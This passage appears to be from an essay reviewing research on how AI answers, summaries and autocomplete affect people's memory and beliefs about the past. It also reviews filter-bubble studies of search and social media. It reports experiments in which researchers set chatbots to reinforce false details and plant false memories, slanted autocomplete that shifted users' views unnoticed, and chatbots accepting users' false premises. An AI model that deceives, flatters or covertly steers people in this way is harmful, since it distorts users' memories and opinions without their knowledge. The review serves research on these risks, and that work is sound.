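For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending queries into Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. People who rechecked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting support for 1.4%. For 7%, the researchers found nothing relevant in the cited pages. These figures show how often the overviews matched their sources, which could themselves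 be wrong, although the cited sites were on average more credible than those on the first page of results.

The 2.7% contradiction rate isn't directly comparable to the EBU's 20% rate for accuracy problems, because the first counts claims and the second counts whole answers. The same system can look much more accurate when researchers count claims. The overviews contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 2.7% chance of contradicting its sources, about 30% of overviews (1 − 0.973¹³) would include at least one such claim. Errors probably cluster in the same overviews, so the true share is likely to be lower.

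Google's AI Overviews may be giving readers more accurate answers that are harder to trace to the original record. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had serious holes.

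A summary can also mislead by making a finding sound more general than it is. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. They looked for summaries that dropped the limits on who had taken part in a study, turned a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or turned a finding into advice. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalization that human-written summaries had. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

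The change of tense is the most relevant here. When "the treatment worked in patients in the 1990s" becomes "the treatment works," the statement is no longer about the past, and the reader loses the date that would prompt a comparison.

### A test on wartime history

Relatively few researchers have measured how AI systems misrepresent history. In *High-Risk Memories*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) examined chatbots' answers about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War, a history that the Russian government exploits to justify its present war. They wrote 74 questions about the Holocaust and about violence against Poles and Ukrainians, and put each one to ChatGPT, Bing Chat (now Copilot) and Bard (now Gemini) in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two coders compared the 666 answers with accounts drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts.

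The researchers collected the answers in September 2023, so the results describe an early generation of chatbots. About half of Bard's answers in English and Ukrainian fully matched the experts' account, and no chatbot did better in any language. Only around 30% of Bard's answers in Russian and Bing Chat's answers in Ukrainian matched. ChatGPT varied less between languages and gave more partly right answers. It put the number of Jews killed in the September 1941 massacre at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, between 30,000 and 60,000, when the actual number was about 33,000.

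In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust correctly, but the chatbots usually did worse on less famous massacres. They tended to do worst on questions about atrocities against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers to these in Ukrainian.

Bard's answers to more than half of the questions contained invented details, from wrong dates to testimony by witnesses who never existed. In one answer, it made the past look better than it was by claiming that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941.

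The chatbots' moral comments were also inconsistent. Bard added phrases such as "dark chapter" to over 80% of its English answers about specific atrocities against Poles, but did so only a quarter as often in Russian. Readers in different languages could therefore get a different sense of how terrible the same event was. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will impose one standard version of the past, although having several inaccurate versions would not be much better.

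Makhortykh and colleagues collected only one answer per question from each chatbot in each language. Because a chatbot's wording varies between attempts, some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Current systems would probably score much better, but the weakness on local subjects reappeared in the Hindi news test more than two years later. Readers are also least likely to know enough about local subjects to spot a mistake.

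### Which errors could move a reference point

An error rate does not show how far people's reference points will shift, because it ignores direction. Suppose that a chatbot gets a share *r* of its answers about some past level wrong. Let *d* be the average error in those answers, counted as positive when it puts the past too close to the present and negative when it puts it too far away. If readers believe what they read, their average reference point shifts by

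*r* × *d*.

A chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, by 10 points in either direction equally often, would have a *d* of zero and would not shift the average reference point. A second chatbot that is wrong only 5% of the time, but always places the past 10 points too close to the present, would shift it by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The second chatbot would still score better on an accuracy test. Developers could also cut a chatbot's error rate sharply by fixing its random mistakes without changing the shift.

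If a chatbot's slant stays the same, people's reference point shifts once and then stops. It drifts only if the slant keeps growing, as it might if each new model were trained on the previous one's answers.

Many of the reported errors look random. They include invented links, statements credited to the wrong person, and altered quotations, which the EBU found in 12% of the answers that quoted anyone. Such errors can ruin an individual answer, but there is no obvious reason they would make the past as a whole look better or worse.

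Outdated answers do err in one direction, because they describe the present as it used to be and so hide recent change. Besides the error about the dead pope, the EBU found that ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, and that Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article when it said a vaccine trial was under way. In the earlier toy model, if every answer about the present were two years out of date, the alarm would come in year 17 instead of year 15. The delay would not grow, and better web search should shorten it.

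Errors that consistently slant in one direction are more worrying. Summaries that omit dates and limits make findings sound as if they apply at any time. AI systems also use English sources in place of local ones, which could matter a great deal for a district whose decline only the local press recorded. Neither error has been shown to make the past generally look more like the present, but both recur across systems, so asking a second chatbot may not help.

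A chatbot that goes along with a user's mistake misses a chance to correct it. For example, someone who grew up when cod were scarce might ask why there have always been so few cod in the North Sea. If the chatbot accepts the premise, it will offer reasons, perhaps all of them sound, and the user will keep the wrong reference point. Suzgun and colleagues tested this weakness only on recent news, where users have other chances to discover the truth.

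None of these accuracy tests measured whether errors about past levels are skewed toward present levels. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots for a few hundred documented past levels, covering both improvements and declines, and scoring the answers as proposed earlier for people's estimates. An average score near zero for both improvements and declines would count against the alarmed writers, even if many individual answers were wrong.

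## Whether AI answers change what people remember and believe

A directional error in AI answers moves people's reference points only if people absorb the answers and retain them. Experiments show that people absorb a good deal from AI systems, including slants and falsehoods, but it is much less clear how long they retain it.

### Accurate history that shifts opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an accurate account of the past can change readers' views on present-day issues. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for university courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

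The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions: Wikipedia's text, a default summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
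|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.14 is small. If opinions are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had the same effect.

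An accurate summary can shift opinion because it has to leave most things out. The Seattle strikers ran kitchens that served thousands of meals, and the city's mayor treated the strike as an attempted revolution. A summary can make strikes look orderly by focusing on the kitchens, or dangerous by focusing on the mayor's fears, and be accurate either way. Researchers use the term "latent bias" for a slant in a model's default answers that no user asked for.

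The evidence for the default summary's effect is fragile. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group. Smaller samples could explain this. With about 480 readers per version, the standard error of *d* is roughly √(2/480), or 0.065, so an effect of 0.14 is just over two standard errors. If each version's readers split evenly into three ideological groups, the standard error rises to 0.11, and the same effect would usually not be significant. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found moderate support for no effect within each group.

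The deliberately slanted summaries gave clearer results. The liberal version moved all three groups in a liberal direction, by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points.

GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in liberal terms, but newer models have replaced it and may lean differently. Wikipedia has its own slants, so the experiment measured how the two sources differed, not how far either was from a neutral account. The experiment also asked for opinions on current issues, and a reader might become more sympathetic to strikes without changing their idea of how common strikes were in 1919.

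### Remembering more of the facts

The same team found that AI summaries can help people learn history. In the first of two experiments in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle strike, either in a blog post by University of Washington experts or in a ChatGPT summary. Those who read the summary answered more factual questions correctly (*d* = 0.48). The design favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the five test questions and their answers and told it to include that information. The blog post also contained the answers, but its writers had not built it around them.

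The second experiment, which compared AI summaries with Wikipedia, was fairer because it used only questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. The effect size was again *d* = 0.48. The sample size, events and four versions match those in the opinion study, so the two papers apparently report different results from the same participants. If so, the group that read the default AI summaries both remembered more facts and ended up slightly more liberal.

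The gain in recall was similar whether or not participants knew that an AI had written the text, and whether or not the text was politically slanted. Karell and colleagues suspect that clear writing explains the gain, since the AI summaries had shorter sentences than Wikipedia and scored as more readable. Clear writing would help people retain a slanted account just as well as a balanced one. The second test covered only facts that every text contained, so it could not measure what readers missed when a summary left something out.

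Using a chatbot to do research is also different from reading a finished summary. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, describes a trial in which André Barcaui, a professor in Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 business students to prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional methods, including ordinary web search. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of questions correctly and the other group 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had spent less time preparing (3.2 hours compared with 5.8), but adjusting for this did not remove the difference in scores. Only 85 students returned for the test, and they had studied AI rather than history.

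AI summaries can also change people's sense of what others think, which is part of what they regard as normal. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated social media discussions. When an AI summarized the arguments in a polarized thread, readers thought the two sides were more balanced than they were, and they changed their opinions less. When a summary instead gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, readers moved further toward the majority than they did after reading only the comments.

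### Chatbots that plant false memories

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot can make people remember things that never happened. The 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One group answered in a written survey, another to a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer.

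The researchers had instructed the language model to reinforce the false details. One question mentioned the place where the robbers got out of their car, although they had arrived on foot. If a participant went along with this, the chatbot confirmed the answer and elaborated on the car. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records. That participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

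The researchers counted how many of the five false details each person accepted in the memory test. They repeated the test a week later.

| Group | False details accepted at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone caused many of the false memories, since even the written survey doubled the control group's rate. The language model's comments raised the rate about 10 percentage points above the scripted chatbot's. This effect persisted for a week, and participants in the language model group remained more confident in their false memories than the control group.

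The gap between the language-model group and the control group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group's false memories almost doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the video with later suggestions or their own imagination. The first memory test may have contributed, since it asked everyone about the false details. Any long-term study of memory will face the same problem, because asking people about the past can change what they remember.

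A later experiment tested memory of written information rather than of a crime. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), 180 people read an article, for example about shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the summary's increase in false memories was too small to rule out chance. The experiment had 36 people in each group and tested memory only in the same session.

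Images can have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 200 people saw a set of photographs and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. People who saw AI-generated videos based on altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. This somewhat supports the worry about fake pictures showing a glacier that hasn't shrunk, although the participants were remembering photographs from earlier in the session rather than a place they knew.

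All these experiments used systems that researchers had set up to mislead, so they show what chatbots can do rather than what they usually do. An ordinary chatbot could produce a milder form of the witness interview's effect if it goes along with a user's false belief, as GPT-5 often did when tested on news questions that contained a false detail.

*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use. Its 28 participants watched a video of a robbery and wrote a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used the default version, and others used one with instructions from a standard eyewitness protocol. An hour later, those who had used the default version judged the intruder more harshly. This suggests that a chatbot's setup can affect how people interpret an event they saw for themselves, but the sample was tiny and no group wrote without AI.

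People may also forget that a claim came from an AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 participants had poor recall of whether an AI or a human had written what they read. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences were their own. If the idea came from working with the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than if the person had done both alone. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right only about 31% of the time.

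Distrust of AI offers less protection when people forget where a claim came from. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still accept a chatbot's claim about the 1950s if they no longer remember its source.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Some of the largest shifts in opinion came from AI autocomplete, a tool that most people barely notice. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote a short essay on a disputed issue while an AI system suggested how to continue. The researchers had instructed the system to favour one side.

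In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments that another group read before writing.

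The second experiment was more rigorous because the researchers had recorded its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved toward the AI's, while the control group's did not. The researchers measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, so the shift might have faded within days.

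This shift of nearly half a point is more than four times the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries, but in this study the researchers had chosen the slant, and participants were writing their own arguments. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The suggestions may also have kept one side's arguments in participants' minds. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier study that found a similar effect with essays about social media.

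About three-quarters of those who received the slanted AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling participants about the bias before or immediately after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their views.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a different kind of warning, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, made the chatbot less persuasive. About 79% of people who received the disclosure remembered it at the end. Such a disclosure would help little against latent bias, though, because a default summary can be slanted without anyone intending to persuade the reader.

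### Two ways that retelling changes memory

Psychologists had studied how conversation alters memory long before chatbots. One of their findings is that selective retelling weakens the memory of what the speaker leaves out. *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* describes the standard experiment. Two people study the same words, sorted into categories such as fruits and tools. One of them then practises recalling some of the fruits aloud while the other listens. Later, both try to recall everything. Both tend to remember fewer of the unmentioned fruits than of the tools, which neither of them practised. Researchers measure the effect as

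(share of tools recalled) − (share of unmentioned fruits recalled).

If people recall 50% of the tools but only 40% of the unmentioned fruits, for example, the effect is 10 percentage points. Recalling some items seems to make related ones harder to recall. This also happens to listeners, probably because they silently recall the items along with the speaker. A partial account can therefore harm memory of what it omits more than saying nothing about the subject would. A retired fisher who keeps hearing about a town's old harbour and boats, but never about the size of the catches, might find the catches harder to recall.

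The effect also occurs with memories of real events, not just word lists. *Memory's Malleability* (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, 2012) describes an experiment in which strangers who had been in New York on September 11, 2001, talked about their memories of that day. Listeners later found it harder to recall unmentioned details of their own experience that were related to what the speaker had said. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* argues that when a community keeps retelling a preferred account, related parts of the past can fade from memory in the same way.

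This applies to AI only within limits. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found the effect for common examples of a category, which come to mind easily, but not for rarer ones. These experiments also used human speakers, and someone skimming a chatbot's answer may silently recall less than a listener would. Most importantly, people can forget only what they once knew. The effect could weaken older people's memories of the 1970s, but a 20-year-old has no such memories, so an omission means never learning the fact.

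People also adopt details from others, which psychologists call social contagion or memory conformity. In a typical experiment, a participant studies a picture and then discusses it with someone secretly working for the researchers, who mentions things that were not in the picture. The participant later reports some of those things as memories. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* reports that this happens at a high rate even when researchers warn participants about the effect just before the test. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* reports that the altered memories can last for at least seven days.

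Trust affects whose details people adopt. *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity* reports an experiment in which people trusted the memory of those they assumed shared their beliefs, even without evidence that they were more accurate. Brown and colleagues add that whoever dominates a conversation shapes the group's memory more than someone the others consider an expert. A chatbot often does most of the talking and tends to agree with its user, so users may readily adopt details from it. However, most of this research is about how people influence each other, and some users may treat a chatbot more like a reference book than a companion.

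Adopting details from other people's accounts of the past is usually sensible. Discussing the past with an accurate partner often makes memory more accurate. The same process could spread a false account of old fish stocks, but it could also spread the figures from a newly digitized ledger.

### What a long-term study would need

None of these experiments measured what people regarded as normal years later. Most tested opinions or recall within the same session, and the longest delay was 45 days, in Barcaui's study. The experiment with talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, measured how people saw the past, but only minutes after the conversation.

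In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects of AI history summaries modest but adds that they could compound with frequent use. Whether they do depends on how much of each shift survives until the next one. Suppose every slanted summary moves a reader by 0.1 points and a share *k* of the accumulated shift remains when the reader sees the next summary. The shift then levels off at

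0.1/(1 − *k*).

If none of the shift from one summary remains by the next (*k* = 0), the total shift never exceeds 0.1 points. If half remains, it levels off at 0.2 points, and if 90% remains, at 1 point. The last figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the hundredth summary affects a reader as much as the first. Even so, persistence could matter more than the size of the first shift, and the experiments on AI history summaries did not measure it.

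To test whether AI answers change what people remember and believe, a study could follow people for at least five years. Researchers would pay a randomly chosen half to use a browser tool that replaces AI answers with ordinary search results, while the rest use AI as usual. They could add a third group whose AI answers always include a past figure and its date, to test a possible remedy. The study should recruit many people aged 16 to 20, who have few memories of their own to compare with an AI system's account.

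At the start, participants would estimate documented past levels of things such as air pollution, rents and bird numbers, some of which have improved and some worsened. The score proposed earlier would show whether they placed the past too close to the present. They would also say what level of each they considered normal and how bad it would have to get before they worried. Researchers would repeat the survey after one month, one year, three years and five years, using some new questions each time so that earlier rounds did not influence people's answers. They would also have to save the AI answers participants received, since companies keep replacing their models.

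The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

people. For a *d* of 0.1, that is 1,568. If half of those who receive the browser tool ignore it, the average difference between the groups falls to 0.05 and *n* rises to 6,272. If 30% of participants also drop out, as in Barcaui's trial, researchers would have to recruit almost 9,000 people per group.

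The alarmed writers would have strong evidence if people who kept using AI estimated past levels as closer to present ones than the search group did, for both improvements and declines, and if the gap grew over the years. A gap that appeared after a month and vanished by the third year would support the sceptics. If AI users became more accurate than the search group, that would support those who expect AI to make the historical record more accessible.

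Even this study could miss a change that affected everyone. People in the search group would still talk to AI users and read articles that journalists had written with AI, so both groups' reference points could shift in the same direction. To detect that, researchers would need to compare both groups with people who answered the same questions before AI answers became common. It is already late to collect those earlier answers, but a large survey now would at least give later researchers a baseline.

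## What became of the filter-bubble predictions

Some writers expect chatbots to change what people take for granted without their noticing. In 2011 the American internet activist Eli Pariser made a similar prediction about personalized search results and social media feeds. Researchers have had 15 years to test his prediction, far longer than they have had to study AI answers.

### Four claims in one

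By 2011 many websites recorded what each visitor clicked on and used those records to choose what the visitor saw next. Pariser, in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book *The Filter Bubble*, argued that this put each person in a "unique universe of information". He thought the bubble was new in three ways. Each person is alone in it, whereas even a cable channel about golf has other viewers. People cannot see the bubble, because Google does not tell them who it thinks they are. They also never choose to enter it, whereas they do choose to turn on Fox News.

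The forecast contains at least four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. People who make the same search or open the same site see different things.
2. The differences follow their politics.
3. People do not notice the filtering.
4. Their views move apart as a result.

Pariser's best-known example supports only the first. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got news, including links about the spill, and the other got investment information. Both were educated, left-leaning women from the northeastern United States, so politics is unlikely to explain the difference.

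In *Filter bubble*, the media scholar Bruns (2019) complains that Pariser never clearly defined the term. Researchers had to supply their own definitions, which makes their results hard to compare. Bruns says a filter bubble emerges when members of a group choose to communicate mainly with one another. His definition leaves out the algorithm and the fact that users can't see it. Bruns cites plenty of evidence that people on Facebook and Twitter encounter others outside their political group. That counts against isolation, but an algorithm could still be filtering what all these people see without their knowing.

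### Search results

Researchers who examined search engines found little evidence for the first two claims. Bruns cites three studies from 2018, all of which found that people with different interests saw largely overlapping results. In one, Google News sent Americans overwhelmingly to long-established national newspapers and television networks. Another found that personalization only slightly affected the diversity of news that German users saw.

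*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared what Google showed people with what they chose to read. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results pages of 276 people around the 2018 American elections and 459 around the 2020 elections. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which sites they visited, whether or not they arrived through Google.

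Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in the average score of their news.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

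In both years the gap in what people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. In 2020 the gap in visits was 0.134, which equals the distance between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. Someone who searches for "border crisis" will probably see different sites from someone who searches for "asylum rights", even if Google has no information about either of them.

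The study had few participants, and its scores applied to whole sites. It could have missed a case like the BP search, where results differed by topic rather than by party. It is also weak evidence about today's search pages, which often open with an AI summary.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Data from Facebook gave the second claim more support. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what all active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of it from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics made up only about 7% of the typical feed, but Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s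 Role in Driving Polarization* notes that the political news people saw was highly segregated by ideology.

Bruns had asked how Facebook's algorithm could tell which of a user's friends shared their politics. Facebook did have an internal tool that estimated the political leaning of every user in the study. But people had chosen most of these friends, pages and groups themselves, so the figures do not measure how much of the sorting the algorithm caused.

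To test the fourth claim, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed people's feeds during the 2020 election. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for a random half of 23,377 volunteers. Over three months, like-minded content averaged 36.2% of their feeds, compared with 53.7% for the other volunteers. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. People with the altered feeds reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

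*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers got feeds that put the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. Another study in the Meta 2020 US election project removed reshared posts and found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to its title as listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

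Meta had temporarily altered the default Facebook feed that these experiments used for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that these changes cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the difference without them would have been only about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods do not match exactly. The criticism concerns what people saw more than what they came to believe.

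*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the project, reports that cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) gives reasons for caution about this result. The cut removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The paper counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, and 12 of the paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees.

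### Experiments that did change views

Newer experiments, most of them run without the platforms' help, have found some effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that 1,256 people completed. The researchers used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

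People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The study also gives some support to the claim that people don't notice filtering. About 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

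Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, constructive posts or reliable news. On average the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years.

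That effect is very small, but imprecision alone does not explain why the 2020 Facebook experiment missed it, since Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations. Their experiment changed whose posts people saw, while the later ones mostly changed what kind of posts people saw. Hostile posts may therefore polarize people more than posts from like-minded people do. Stray and colleagues also found no improvement in news knowledge, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Beliefs about the past are more like knowledge than like feelings about a political party, so this result favours the sceptics.

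*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant of these experiments for reference points. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Seven weeks of the algorithm moved people who had been using the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction in their views on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no detectable effect, and that group was large enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

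A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) as well as for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Because it shifted both groups' feeds in the same direction, this was not quite a filter bubble. Only Republicans and independents seem to have changed their views, though the sample was too small to be sure. If that is right, opinions did move apart somewhat, but because the two groups responded differently to the same shift. Affective polarization did not change.

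Other controlled experiments have produced conflicting results on personalization itself. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube had limited effects on polarization (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalization with rewards for engagement polarized the audience and increased its consumption of ideologically extreme content.

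### Chatbots may bring people together

Readers do much of the filtering themselves when they choose from a page of links, but a chatbot that gives one answer does most of it for them. This could reduce political separation, because the results Google showed Republicans and Democrats differed much less than what they went on to read. But any slant in the answer would then reach both groups, with fewer other sources to offset it.

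Pariser feared that people would lose a shared frame of reference. With chatbots, the danger may be that millions of people share an inaccurate one, which is similar to the memory scholars' worry about a standard version of the past. The evidence described earlier is mixed. The models in Shur-Ofry's study named a narrower range of historical figures than people did, but the models in the Vienna murder game disagreed about the killer's motive.

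In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both convergence and separation. In June 2026 they asked 11 models from China, the United States and Europe about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. They asked in 12 languages and collected 75,896 usable answers.

The most famous claimants appeared almost everywhere. The answers named Alexander Graham Bell, the Wright brothers, Isaac Newton and Guglielmo Marconi 98% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of the language. Since each model supplied about an eleventh of the answers, none can have left out any of these names in much more than a fifth of its own. For less dominant claimants, the language of the question mattered more:

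| Claimant | Named when asked in the claimant's language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | 71% (Korean) | 59% |

Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that claimant's name appearing by about 80%, so a name that would otherwise appear in half the answers would appear in 64%. The cause is uncertain. The length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question did not explain the effect, although Wikipedia is a poor proxy for everything a model learned from.

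Here the answers differ by language rather than by individual. A Russian speaker who asks about radio is in the same position as millions of other Russian speakers, so Pariser's point about being alone does not apply. His point about invisibility still applies, because the user gets no indication that the answer would have been different in Portuguese.

Only 4.6% of the answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor, but the share was 11.2% when the question was "Who invented X?" without naming the rivals. It was 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. Rates also varied between models, from 1% or 2% to about 12%, partly because some models wrote longer answers.

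Language models coded all of these answers. Two of the models agreed 98.4% of the time on which people an answer named, but no human coders checked them. The researchers also sent every question without earlier conversation, so they could not observe personalization. Chatbots that remember their users could still produce something closer to Pariser's bubble. A user who had often complained about immigration and one who had often praised it might get different accounts of the 1950s, and neither would see the other's answer.

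### A shift that both sides share

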